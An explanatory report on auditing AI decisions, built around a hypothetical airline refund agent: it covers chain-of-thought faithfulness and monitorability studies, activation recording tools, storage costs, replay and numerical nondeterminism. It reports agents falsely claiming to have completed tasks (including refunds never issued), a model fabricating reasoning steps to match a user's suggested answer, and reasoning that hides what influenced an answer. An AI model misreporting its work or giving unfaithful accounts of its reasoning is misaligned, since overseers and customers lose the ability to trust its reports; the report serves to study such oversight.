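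A model produces its reasoning one token at a time, just as it produces its reply, and the text contains only the tokens, not the activations behind them. The passenger's angry tone could change those activations, and therefore the answer, without any mention of her tone in the reasoning. Her message can also affect the refusal directly, because attention lets the model use the activations for her message while it produces the reply.

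Training doesn't guarantee an accurate record either. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), training a reasoning model amounts to a search for the text that best helps it reach a highly rewarded answer. Text can help the model do that without being an accurate account of anything. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the wording of the reasoning, but the full study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), notes that training pressure on the final answer sometimes affects the reasoning too.

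### How a model added 36 and 59

Addition provides a clear example of a mismatch between how a model says it reached an answer and how it did. Researchers at Anthropic asked a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school. The researchers traced its activations and found that it had used a different method, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises.

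| Step | What the model described | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry the 1 | A kind of lookup: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5 |
| Size | 3 + 5 + the carried 1 = 9 tens | A separate, rough estimate of the total, made in parallel |
| Result | 95 | The number of about that size that ends in 5 |

The second method works because only one number in the estimated range has the right last digit. If the rough estimate puts the total from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95. The method needs no carrying because the tens never depend on the result for the units.

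The lookup affects the model's output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found it active in a very different context, when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The publication year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" lookup with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

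Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had to learn to add on its own. The model's description of carrying the 1 is a justification of 95 in ISO/IEC's sense, because it gives information that would be sufficient to reach the answer. It isn't the rationale, because the model has no carrying step, so an engineer couldn't correct the model's addition by fixing that step.

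Reasoning written before an answer is sometimes more accurate than that description, which came afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues found that when a problem called for the square root of 64, the model did compute it, and got 8 even if the user suggested a wrong answer. They then gave it a problem it couldn't easily do, which involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine because that would lead to the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to lead to the new one.

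These cases show that such mismatches happen, but not how often. The tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

### Planting a reason and looking for it in the text

Researchers use hints to estimate how often a model's reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

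*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts two earlier studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert could influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint, including expert opinions ("a Stanford professor indicates the answer is A") and hidden answer keys. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

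Young then ran the six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions in seven versions, one without a hint and one with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in those cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. A supplier therefore can't assume that a general figure for "reasoning models" applies to its own model.

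Young also searched the text for keywords that acknowledge a hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint acknowledged than someone who can read the reasoning.

### What a missing hint means

These percentages are less certain than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Multiple-choice questions add to the uncertainty, because a model that was wrong the first time may answer correctly on a second try without using the hint.

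A more basic objection is that an incomplete account can still be accurate about what it includes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied other tests to reasoning from three small models that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the answers depended partly on the text even though it didn't mention the hint.

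The refund agent could behave the same way. Her angry tone might lead the model to write down a strict reading of the fare rules, and that reading might then lead to the refusal. The written reasoning would be part of the cause, but it would leave out the influence of her tone.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 answers per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ of them mentions the hint. If 2 of 10 do, the chance that a random five include at least one is

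$$1-\binom{8}{5}\Big/\binom{10}{5} = 1-\frac{56}{252} \approx 78\%$$

With the professor hint, one model reached close to 90% at 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 50%. The researchers take the increase as a sign that much of the reasoning was incomplete rather than false. That seems too generous, because repeated tries will raise any nonzero rate, and the conversation with the passenger produced only one text. More samples hardly helped when the hint was a hidden answer key or a pattern of black squares. Still, the result suggests that after a complaint it would be useful to run the case again several times and read all the reasoning.

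Hints are artificial, of course. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found mismatches on ordinary prompts too, though at fairly low rates.

### When a model needs the text

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing the next token. It can solve longer problems by writing down intermediate results, which then become part of its input. Most people multiply 4,657 by 3,286 on paper for much the same reason. If the answer depends on that working, the text has to contain it in some form.

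METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this idea. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, so that guessing wouldn't work. It kept the problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, then supplied 131 kinds of clues to the answers, from a plain statement to a riddle buried in an email thread. METR also measured how well the model could decode each clue without writing anything.

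Among 21,272 runs with clues that a model couldn't decode without writing, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. That is a remarkable result, but reasoning that did either one was enough to pass. On a stricter measure that counted only open mentions of the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. Similarly, a refund log could show a correct calculation of a partial refund but omit that the percentage came from last year's policy page. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues at all, which may have made mentions more common.

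More recent models show the same pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave 11 models 60 science questions each, with either a plain hint or a coded hint. A coded hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 26 mod 4 = 2, which corresponds to C.

Every model followed plain hints without mentioning them, and did so more often than it would have picked the hinted option by chance. The excess ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With coded hints, the excess was never more than 5 points. Some of that drop may be because models ignored hints that were too much trouble to decode, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

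Models also differ in which tasks they can do without writing out the steps. Most of the 11 had to write out the multiplication of large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Newer models have come out since, so what models can do without text has probably changed. Models often wrote out the decoding even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and Hao don't know why, so we can't assume this will continue.

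The written reasoning in the refund case is therefore weak evidence of how the agent reached its answer. Applying "basic fare, no refund" takes very little computation, and a model could do it without writing any text. The reasoning would be much more informative if the agent had to work out what it owed a family of five after two of their four flights had changed.

### How much a reader can learn from it

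An investigator may not need a complete record of a model's reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that leaves out "2 × 2 = 4" in the middle of a long multiplication. The text is incomplete, but anyone who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. The researchers therefore measure *monitorability*, or how well a reader of the text can predict a specific fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

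In the 2025 study, the reader was another language model. Guan and colleagues scored it on 13 evaluations by multiplying the share of real cases it flagged by the share of other cases it correctly left unflagged. A reader that flags 90% of real cases and 5% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging every case scores 0.

Readers who saw only the reasoning did much better than those who saw only the agent's actions and final answers, and readers who saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually more revealing. Most of the leading models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", though the readers were all OpenAI models, which may have skewed the results in favour of the OpenAI models tested.

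One exception was a test of whether a model's judgment of a dispute shifts to please the user, where the scores were very low. Another was a test in which tools failed or vital information was missing, and some agents falsely told the user they had done the task. Guan and colleagues found runs in which the reasoning contained no sign of the lie, and they point out that telling such a lie probably requires no reasoning. The supplier's agent did much the same in the 24 test cases where it reported a refund it never issued.

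Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) instead measures whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the same output. Several leading models scored high on hard benchmarks. But reasoning that is enough to reach an answer is again a justification, so the schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 would easily score high too.

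If a model writes no reasoning, none of this evidence is available. Some designs might one day do their intermediate work entirely in activations. Guan and colleagues use the scores from actions and answers alone as a guide to what a reader could still detect, and those scores were generally quite low. Ordinary models come close to writing no reasoning when a company sets them to reason very little, as an airline might do to get faster replies.

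### Outsiders often get a summary

Many developers don't show customers the original reasoning text. When Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with others, they had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, because those models return only summaries of their reasoning. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT models, also return summaries. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can keep the full reasoning text.

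A summary of the reasoning leaves things out by design, and it could easily omit the single line about a voucher. The experiments that used full reasoning don't show how much of its value remains in a summary. An airline could also store a summary in a log field labelled "reasoning", and a certifier would have no way to tell that it wasn't the full text.

A summary also isn't enough to replay the model's computation, because the model computed its reply from input that included the original reasoning. An airline that has only a summary would need the full text, which the model's developer may not have kept.

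### What an investigator can do with it

Suppose the agent's reasoning includes the line "Policy page: no refunds on basic fares." This gives the engineer a lead to test with reruns, say 100 with last year's page and 100 with the current one. If the agent refuses 30 times with the old page and 5 times with the new one, and the old page never prevents a refusal, then the old page accounts for at least 25 of the 30 refusals, or 83%. Guan and colleagues use the same reasoning to set a minimum for how many cases their reader should catch. The passenger's refusal could still have been one of the other five, so the reruns don't prove that the page caused it.

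The results of automatic searches of the reasoning also need checking. METR built a detector that caught 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it hadn't. If a detector with the same error rates searched 10,000 conversations for a fault that affected 100 of them, it would find 99 and wrongly flag about 376 others. Roughly four in five alarms would be false, but reviewers would have to check only about 475 conversations instead of 10,000.

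A standard could therefore reasonably require companies to keep the full written reasoning and to label any summary as a summary. It shouldn't let them record that text as the cause of a decision, as an airline might to reach level 4 of IEEE 7001. It also shouldn't let an investigator rule out the voucher note as a cause because the reasoning never mentions it. The note is in the behaviour log, and rerunning the case without it is a much better test of whether it affected the decision.

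## What can be recorded inside a model, and what does it cost?

Engineers can save every number a model computes while it answers, but the activations alone take up roughly 200,000 times as much space as the text. It is usually cheaper to keep the text and a copy of the model, and recompute the numbers if needed. The main complication is that a second run doesn't always give exactly the same numbers.

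Someone investigating the refused refund might want four kinds of internal record:

- The output probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary at each step. They might show that the refusal only narrowly beat "I can refund that".
- The activations after each layer.
- The attention weights. Each layer has many attention *heads* working in parallel, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much it contributes to the current one.
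- The expert choices. Many large models split the feed-forward step into sub-networks called *experts* and run only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, picks 6 of 384 in each layer, according to the company's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### How software copies the numbers

Engineers usually record a model's internal values with a *hook*, a short piece of code attached to one component of the model, such as a layer. PyTorch, the software in which most open models are written, runs the hook on the component's output each time the component finishes. The hook copies the output to memory or disk, and the model continues with the original.

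A plain PyTorch hook gives access only to a component's inputs and outputs. Attention weights are particularly hard to get, because fast implementations of attention never write the full set to memory. An engineer can switch to a slower implementation, or save the *queries* and *keys* (the numbers from which a head computes its weights) and calculate the weights afterwards.

Several free tools build on hooks. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) introduced NNsight, a library that lets researchers read almost any internal value. Other tools work inside vLLM, a popular program for running models for many users at once. They include the British government's *vLLM-Lens* and IBM's vLLM Hook (Ko, Fang and colleagues, *vLLM Hook v1*, 2026). *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, which works with both vLLM and ordinary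 PyTorch models.

| Tool | What it records | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Inputs and outputs of any component | 34–60% |
| NNsight | Almost any internal value | 54–71% |
| DMI-Lib | Almost any internal value | 0.4–6.8% |
| vLLM-Lens | Activations after chosen layers | About 20%, for one layer |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Activations, queries and keys | "Small" |

The first three figures come from one test by Yu and colleagues, which recorded at seven points per layer in models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The other two come from the tools' own developers and aren't directly comparable. DMI-Lib is faster mainly because it copies the numbers to a separate part of the graphics chip's memory and moves them out in the background, while a plain hook makes the model wait.

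These tools now work on very large models. *vLLM-Lens* took under four and a half minutes to run three lie detectors over 371 test samples on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. It works with Inspect, the British evaluation software, so an evaluator can collect activations in the same run that produces the score.

Recording a model's internal values can slightly change its computation. Serving software merges steps to run the model faster, and a recording hook between two merged steps forces the software to separate them, which can change rounding. Yu and colleagues found that most hooks left a small model's output bit-for-bit identical, but hooks on queries and keys changed it.

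### The storage sum

The size of the activation record is easy to estimate: multiply the number of layers by the width (how many numbers each layer holds per token), the bytes per number and the number of tokens. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives DeepSeek-V3 61 layers and a width of 7,168. At two bytes per number,

$$61 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 = 874{,}496 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.87 \text{ MB per token}$$

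The table extends this to the other records, assuming a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and, for the expert choices, V4-Pro's six experts per layer.

| Record | One token | A million-token task |
|---|---|---|
| The text | About 4 bytes | About 4 MB |
| Expert choices | 0.7 KB | 0.7 GB |
| Activations after one layer | 14 KB | 14 GB |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 256 KB | 256 GB |
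| Activations after every layer | 0.87 MB | 0.87 TB |
| Attention weights | Grows with the text | 7,800 TB |

Some newer models need less space than V3, and others need more. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 40 layers and a width of 5,120, which works out to 0.41 MB per token. V4-Pro has the same number of layers and the same width as V3, but it carries four lists per token between layers instead of one, so a full copy takes 3.5 MB per token.

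The 0.87 MB covers only the running total after each layer. The software in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also saves what the attention and feed-forward steps each added, which would triple the storage needed.

A conversation about a refund might take 5,000 tokens, compared with a million for a long agent job, and produce 4.4 GB of activations. If the airline had 10,000 such conversations a day and kept the activations for six months, the minimum the AI Act sets for high-risk systems' logs, it would need about 8,000 TB of storage. That is a lot for a customer-service department, but AI companies store such quantities for research. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110,000 TB to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for models of up to 27 billion parameters.

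If the supplier's evaluation made five attempts at each of 200 requests, with 5,000 tokens per attempt, the saved activations would take up 4.4 TB, which fits on one large hard drive. Storage costs are therefore a poor reason not to save activations during a test, even though they are a good reason not to save them for every customer.

Recording speed can be a tighter limit than storage space. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting activations from a large model on 3 billion tokens of text, about half of English Wikipedia. This would have taken about a year at 100 tokens a second, so the company modified its serving software to process tens of thousands a second. At 10,000 tokens a second, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 produces 8.7 GB of activations every second. If the connection between the graphics chip and the rest of the computer can't transfer data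 that fast, the operator has to slow the model down or discard some of the data.

### Why attention weights are so much worse

A token's activations take up the same space wherever it comes in the text. Its attention weights don't, because every head stores one weight for each token up to that point. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each layer, so the record for the token at position $t$ is

$$61 \times 128 \times t \times 2 = 15{,}616\,t \text{ bytes}$$

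This becomes larger than the activations at the 56th token, about two sentences into the passenger's conversation. The last token of a million-token task would need 15.6 GB on its own. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the size of the whole record, so 5,000 tokens take 195 GB and a million take 7,800 TB.

Collecting this data is also slow. When Yu and colleagues recorded everything they could, including attention weights, the model took roughly seven to eight times as long to read its input.

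V4-Pro avoids most of this growth by using a different kind of attention. About half its layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and attend to at most 1,024 of those entries, while the rest merge every 128 tokens into one. Every layer also attends to the latest 128 tokens individually. By my arithmetic, this shrinks the record for the millionth token from 15.6 GB to about 70 MB, but also makes it less precise. If the airline's $300 instruction shares an entry with 120 tokens about baggage, a high weight on that entry doesn't show which of those tokens mattered.

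Saving queries and keys also avoids the problem, because their size grows only in proportion to the length of the text. vLLM Hook saves them for the attention heads an engineer selects.

### Recording less

An operator that wants some internal records without all of this can cut down in several ways, each with its own blind spot.

The airline can reduce the slowdown by recording only some conversations. DMI-Lib does this automatically when the connection is overloaded, which in one test cut the slowdown from 692% to 56%. A random sample is good for estimating how often a known signal appears across all customers, but it is nearly useless for investigating a complaint, because a 1% sample would leave out 99 of every 100 passengers who complain. DMI-Lib can also prioritise requests that match a pattern, such as those that mention a refund, but this catches only the kinds of problems that somebody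 expected.

Another option is to keep fewer layers, heads or tokens. Saving a single layer takes 14 KB per token instead of 874 KB. The sample settings for spotting malicious instructions in Ko and colleagues' paper go much further, listing 41 heads and saving queries only for the last token. Those heads matter for that one purpose, but if something else caused the refusal, the evidence might be in a layer or head that nobody saved.

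The smallest record is the output of a detector such as a *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations and returns a score. One of the probes for vLLM Hook estimates the chance that an agent's next action will follow an instruction hidden in a tool's result. The airline could store that score for every step in almost no space. But once the activations are gone, nobody can check the score or later apply a better probe to the same conversation.

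Developers can sometimes save space and lose almost no information. While training V4, DeepSeek needed full output probabilities from more than ten other models, which was too much data to store even on disk. Its engineers saved only the activations after the last layer and recomputed the probabilities when they needed them. For a model as wide as V3, that means storing 14 KB per token instead of 256 KB. Replay extends this idea by saving only the tokens and recomputing everything else.

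### Replaying a conversation

During a replay, the model processes the whole recorded text, including the agent's output, without generating new tokens, and hooks copy whichever activations the engineer wants. Engineers therefore don't have to decide in advance which layers will matter.

If every token of the reply is recorded, the random seed is needed only to generate the reply again from scratch, for example to check whether a developer has falsified its records.

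DeepSeek already relies on a similar method. During training, its software saves each token as the model produces it. If a machine fails, the software runs the model over the saved tokens to rebuild the lost working state. For agents, it also logs every command and result, and when an interrupted session resumes, it returns the saved results instead of running the commands again. An airline would need the same precaution, because a replay connected to the live payment system could issue a real refund.

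The transcript may not match what the model received. In ordinary chats, V4 discards its earlier written reasoning whenever the user sends a new message, but it keeps all of it when using tools. An investigator who pasted the complete transcript of an ordinary chat back into the model would therefore include reasoning that the model did not have when it wrote its later replies.

Storing the weights takes fairly little space. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them stored in half a byte each, so one copy takes about 0.8 TB, roughly as much as V3's activations for a single million-token task. That one copy would be enough for every conversation the version ever had. Running the model is harder for outsiders. *NNsight and NDIF* estimates that even a 530-billion-parameter model needs about 1 TB of memory on graphics chips.

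### Why the numbers can come out differently

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \rightarrow 1000 + 4 \rightarrow 1000$$

$$1000 + (4 + 4) \rightarrow 1000 + 8 \rightarrow 1010$$

The exact answer is 1,008. In the first line, each 4 is too small to change the rounded total, but in the second the 4s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change it. Real chips keep more digits, but a layer adds up thousands of numbers, so small differences are common.

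In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributed these differences to the number of requests a server handles at once. The server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The passenger's activations could therefore depend on how many other people were writing to the airline at that moment. This is a better explanation than the one many engineers had given, that parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order.

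The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to zero so that the software always picked the most probable token. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

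That difference is harmless, but a change of batch can also change what an agent does. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested 188 requests in which a model had to call a piece of software, and two of the calls changed when the batch changed. If a refund agent's choice between paying and refusing were nearly tied, a busy server could make it refuse a refund it would otherwise have paid.

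Replaying the recorded tokens prevents most of this trouble because the text stays the same. Small differences in the activations remain, and when two experts score almost equally, one of these differences could occasionally change which expert is chosen and produce a larger difference. An engineer could detect this by comparing the expert choices in the replay with the original ones, if the airline had kept them.

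### Getting exactly the same numbers

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the model's basic operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 60% longer.

Others soon reduced the overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another program for serving models, built on the lab's code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting overhead at about 34%. DeepSeek wrote its own versions of these operations for V4 and reports minimal overhead.

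The rewritten operations can slow down every customer's requests when only one customer needs repeatable results. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which the speed of an 11-request batch fell by 56% when one request had to be repeatable. It proposes running everything at full speed, then checking only the requests that must be repeatable and redoing any part that differs. *CoRun* (2026) keeps standard operations for most of the work and pads batches to a fixed size, so that the order of addition doesn't change.

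Qi and colleagues also keep the batch size fixed, but they guarantee consistent results only for chosen requests. In their tests, this took 0.5–0.8% longer than ordinary PyTorch batching. That slowdown is small enough for everyday use, although the largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, and the guarantee holds only for one fixed combination of hardware, software and batch size. They also found that one standard component on a common chip gave varying results even with a single request in the batch, until they switched it off.

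Older cases are harder to replay because the hardware may have changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of graphics chips can change a model's answers, especially for models that reason at length. If the airline replaces its servers before a lawyer asks for a replay, it will still have the weights and tokens, but the last digits of the recomputed values may not match the originals.

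### What to require routinely, and what on request

A standard could sensibly require a company to save the following every time a model runs:

- the exact tokens that went in and came out, with the results of any tool calls
- the version of the weights, the settings and the random seed
- the software version, the type and number of chips, and the batch size
- the probabilities of the 20 or so likeliest tokens at each step
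- the expert choices, if the model has experts, and any detector scores the company already computes.

The probabilities would show whether a refusal was close to a tie and whether a replay matches the original. Each token and its probability take eight bytes, so 20 pairs take 160 bytes. Adding the expert choices brings the internal part of the record to less than 1 KB per token, or under 5 MB for the passenger's whole conversation.

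The company should provide activations on request, for a particular complaint or a set of test cases, and could produce them by replay. The requester should be able to choose the layers. Requests for attention weights should name particular heads and a short passage of text. A standard could also require evaluators to use repeatable arithmetic for the tests, where speed matters less than it does when a customer is waiting for a reply.

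All of this depends on the supplier keeping old weights for as long as it keeps the logs. A supplier that can't promise this should have to save the activations from its test runs before it deletes the weights.

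## Why is a complete record of a model's internal numbers not an explanation?

A complete record gives the value of every number a model computed, but not what those numbers represented or which of them affected the answer. If the refund agent ran on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, an engineer could recompute all 4.4 GB of activations behind the passenger's conversation and still not know whether her angry tone had caused the agent to refuse. There are several reasons for this, most of which apply even to a network small enough to work through by hand.

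### A network with two internal numbers

The network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). It computes two internal numbers and combines them:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$\text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The max step turns any negative number into zero, as many real networks do. Researchers would call $h_1$ and $h_2$ the network's units, and their values are its activations. The network has only four possible inputs, so its complete log is short:

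| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on.

Suppose the log has only the first three rows because nobody turned on both inputs while it was running. In those rows, $h_2$ is always zero and the output always equals $h_1$. An investigator might reasonably conclude that $h_2$ does nothing and that the network computes "at least one input is on".

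Another network does compute that, using the same two units but with $h_1 - h_2$ as its last step. Its log matches the first three rows and differs only in the fourth, where its output is 1. A log can therefore contain every internal number for every input tried so far and still fit two networks that will give different outputs on the next input.

The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. A network with 10 on/off inputs has 1,024 input combinations, and each combination missing from the log doubles the number of yes-or-no rules that fit the log. If the log covers 1,000 of them, the missing 24 leave $2^{24}$ rules, or about 17 million. A log of the refund agent could cover only a tiny fraction of the messages that customers might write. Someone who has the weights can run more messages, but has to guess which ones would be revealing.

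### Changing a number on purpose

Even the complete four-row log does not show why the output drops to 0 in the last row. In that row $h_1$ rises to 2 and $h_2$ rises to 1, and either rise could be responsible for the drop.

We can't settle this from the log because a different network could produce the same one. Suppose a network computes the same $h_1$ and $h_2$ but ignores $h_2$ in its last step, which is $h_1 \times (2 - h_1)$. Its outputs are also 0, 1, 1 and 0, so its log matches the original network's in all four rows. But $h_2$ has no effect on the output here, whereas it switches the answer off in the original network.

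An intervention separates them. The investigator turns both inputs on, forces $h_2$ to zero, and lets the rest of the calculation run:

$$\text{original: } 2 - 2 \times 0 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{other: } 2 \times (2 - 2) = 0$$

The original network's output changes from 0 to 2, so $h_2$ was holding it down. The other network's output stays at 0.

The airline's engineers could face the same question if they found that some of the agent's activations closely follow how angry a customer sounds and are high in conversations where the agent wrongly refused a refund. But angry customers may also have more complicated bookings, and the complications may cause the refusals. To find out, the engineers would have to weaken the anger signal while the model reads the customer's message and see whether a refusal becomes less likely.

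Interventions need care because they can put a network in a state that never arises in normal use. Here, setting $h_2$ to 0 while $h_1$ is 2 creates such a state, and the resulting output of 2 is one the network never normally gives. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, note a common criticism that setting units to zero is somewhat arbitrary, so the test can misrepresent what a unit does when the whole network is running. Many researchers instead substitute the unit's average value or its value on another input. Zero is a fair choice in this example because $h_2$ is zero on the other three inputs.

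### Every transistor in a games console

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether methods that neuroscientists use on brains could explain a chip when the researchers had a full record of its activity and could intervene without limit. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and it produced about 1.5 GB of data per second. Jonas and Kording could read or alter any transistor at any moment.

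Engineers designed the chip, so the results could be checked against a known explanation of how it works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers, which are small stores. The circuit that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would have recovered at least some of this hierarchy.

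| Method | What it found | Why that was misleading or unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and 186 stopped only one game | No transistor is specific to a game; they carry out simple functions such as adding |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the screen | Some closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel | Those transistors had no direct connection with its brightness |
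| Look for rhythms in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | They were by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's activity predicts another's | Some true links, such as from the registers to the accumulator (a store for results) | In Pitfall it missed the obvious link back |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | This gave little insight into how the chip processes information |

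No method recovered the hierarchy.

The second row matters most because disabling a transistor is an intervention. It showed that 186 transistors were necessary for one game and not for the others. That is a true causal finding, but we learn almost nothing from it about what those transistors do. The test was also narrow, because a game passed if it drew its first frame, and nobody played it. Disabling another 1,565 transistors made no difference to any of the games, but that is a bit like removing $h_2$ and then checking only the first three rows.

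One reply is that the methods failed, which is no argument against recording. Jonas and Kording agree, writing that neuroscientists would not understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking", and they suggest some better ones. An experimenter could disable transistors while the processor repeats a single operation, search for an adder knowing that processors contain them, or use better software to look for hierarchy directly. Jonas and Kording also consider the complete wiring diagram a crucial first step, since the simulation they experimented on depended on it.

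The reply seems right, since thousands of engineers do understand this chip. It is less encouraging for language models, at least for now. The 6502's designers divided it into parts, named them and wrote down what each was for. Nobody did this for the refund agent's model, so its engineers have no design documents to check their findings against and don't know what to look for in place of an adder.

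### Concepts that share units

Individual activations in a language model are often harder to read than a transistor, because several concepts can share the same units. Here is an invented case. A layer with only two units has to keep track of three facts about a conversation, and represents each fact as a pattern across both units:

| Fact | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is angry | 1 | 0 |
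| The fare is basic | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| The airline cancelled the flight | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When more than one fact is true, the units hold the sum of the facts' patterns. A later layer can score each fact by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in that fact's pattern and adding the results. If only "basic fare" is true, it scores about 1 and the other two facts score about −0.5, which a max step would raise to zero. If the customer is angry and the fare is basic, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and each of those two facts scores about 0.5. If all three facts are true, the patterns cancel and both units hold zero, as they do when none are true.

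The arrangement works well as long as the three facts are rarely true together. Researchers call it *superposition*, and it lets a network represent more concepts than it has units.

An engineer who looks up unit 1 in the log will find the value 0.5. She can't tell from this whether the customer is angry, because all three facts affect unit 1. She needs the table of patterns, which isn't in the log. To reconstruct that table for one layer of a model like DeepSeek-V3, she would have to find an unknown number of patterns across 7,168 numbers.

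Her search also assumes that the model stores concepts roughly as patterns that add up, an idea called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a large debate about this hypothesis. Some single units seem to be meaningful, and Andrej Karpathy found one in a language model in 2015. Many current methods instead rely on patterns across units. But several recent studies have found concepts that models store in more complicated ways, and a search for simple patterns could miss them.

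### Several explanations for one network

Suppose the small network has a third unit, $h_3$, which is an exact copy of $h_2$. Its last step is now

$$\text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2 - 2h_3$$

and any output above 0.5 counts as a yes. The four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and −2, so the answers are the same as before.

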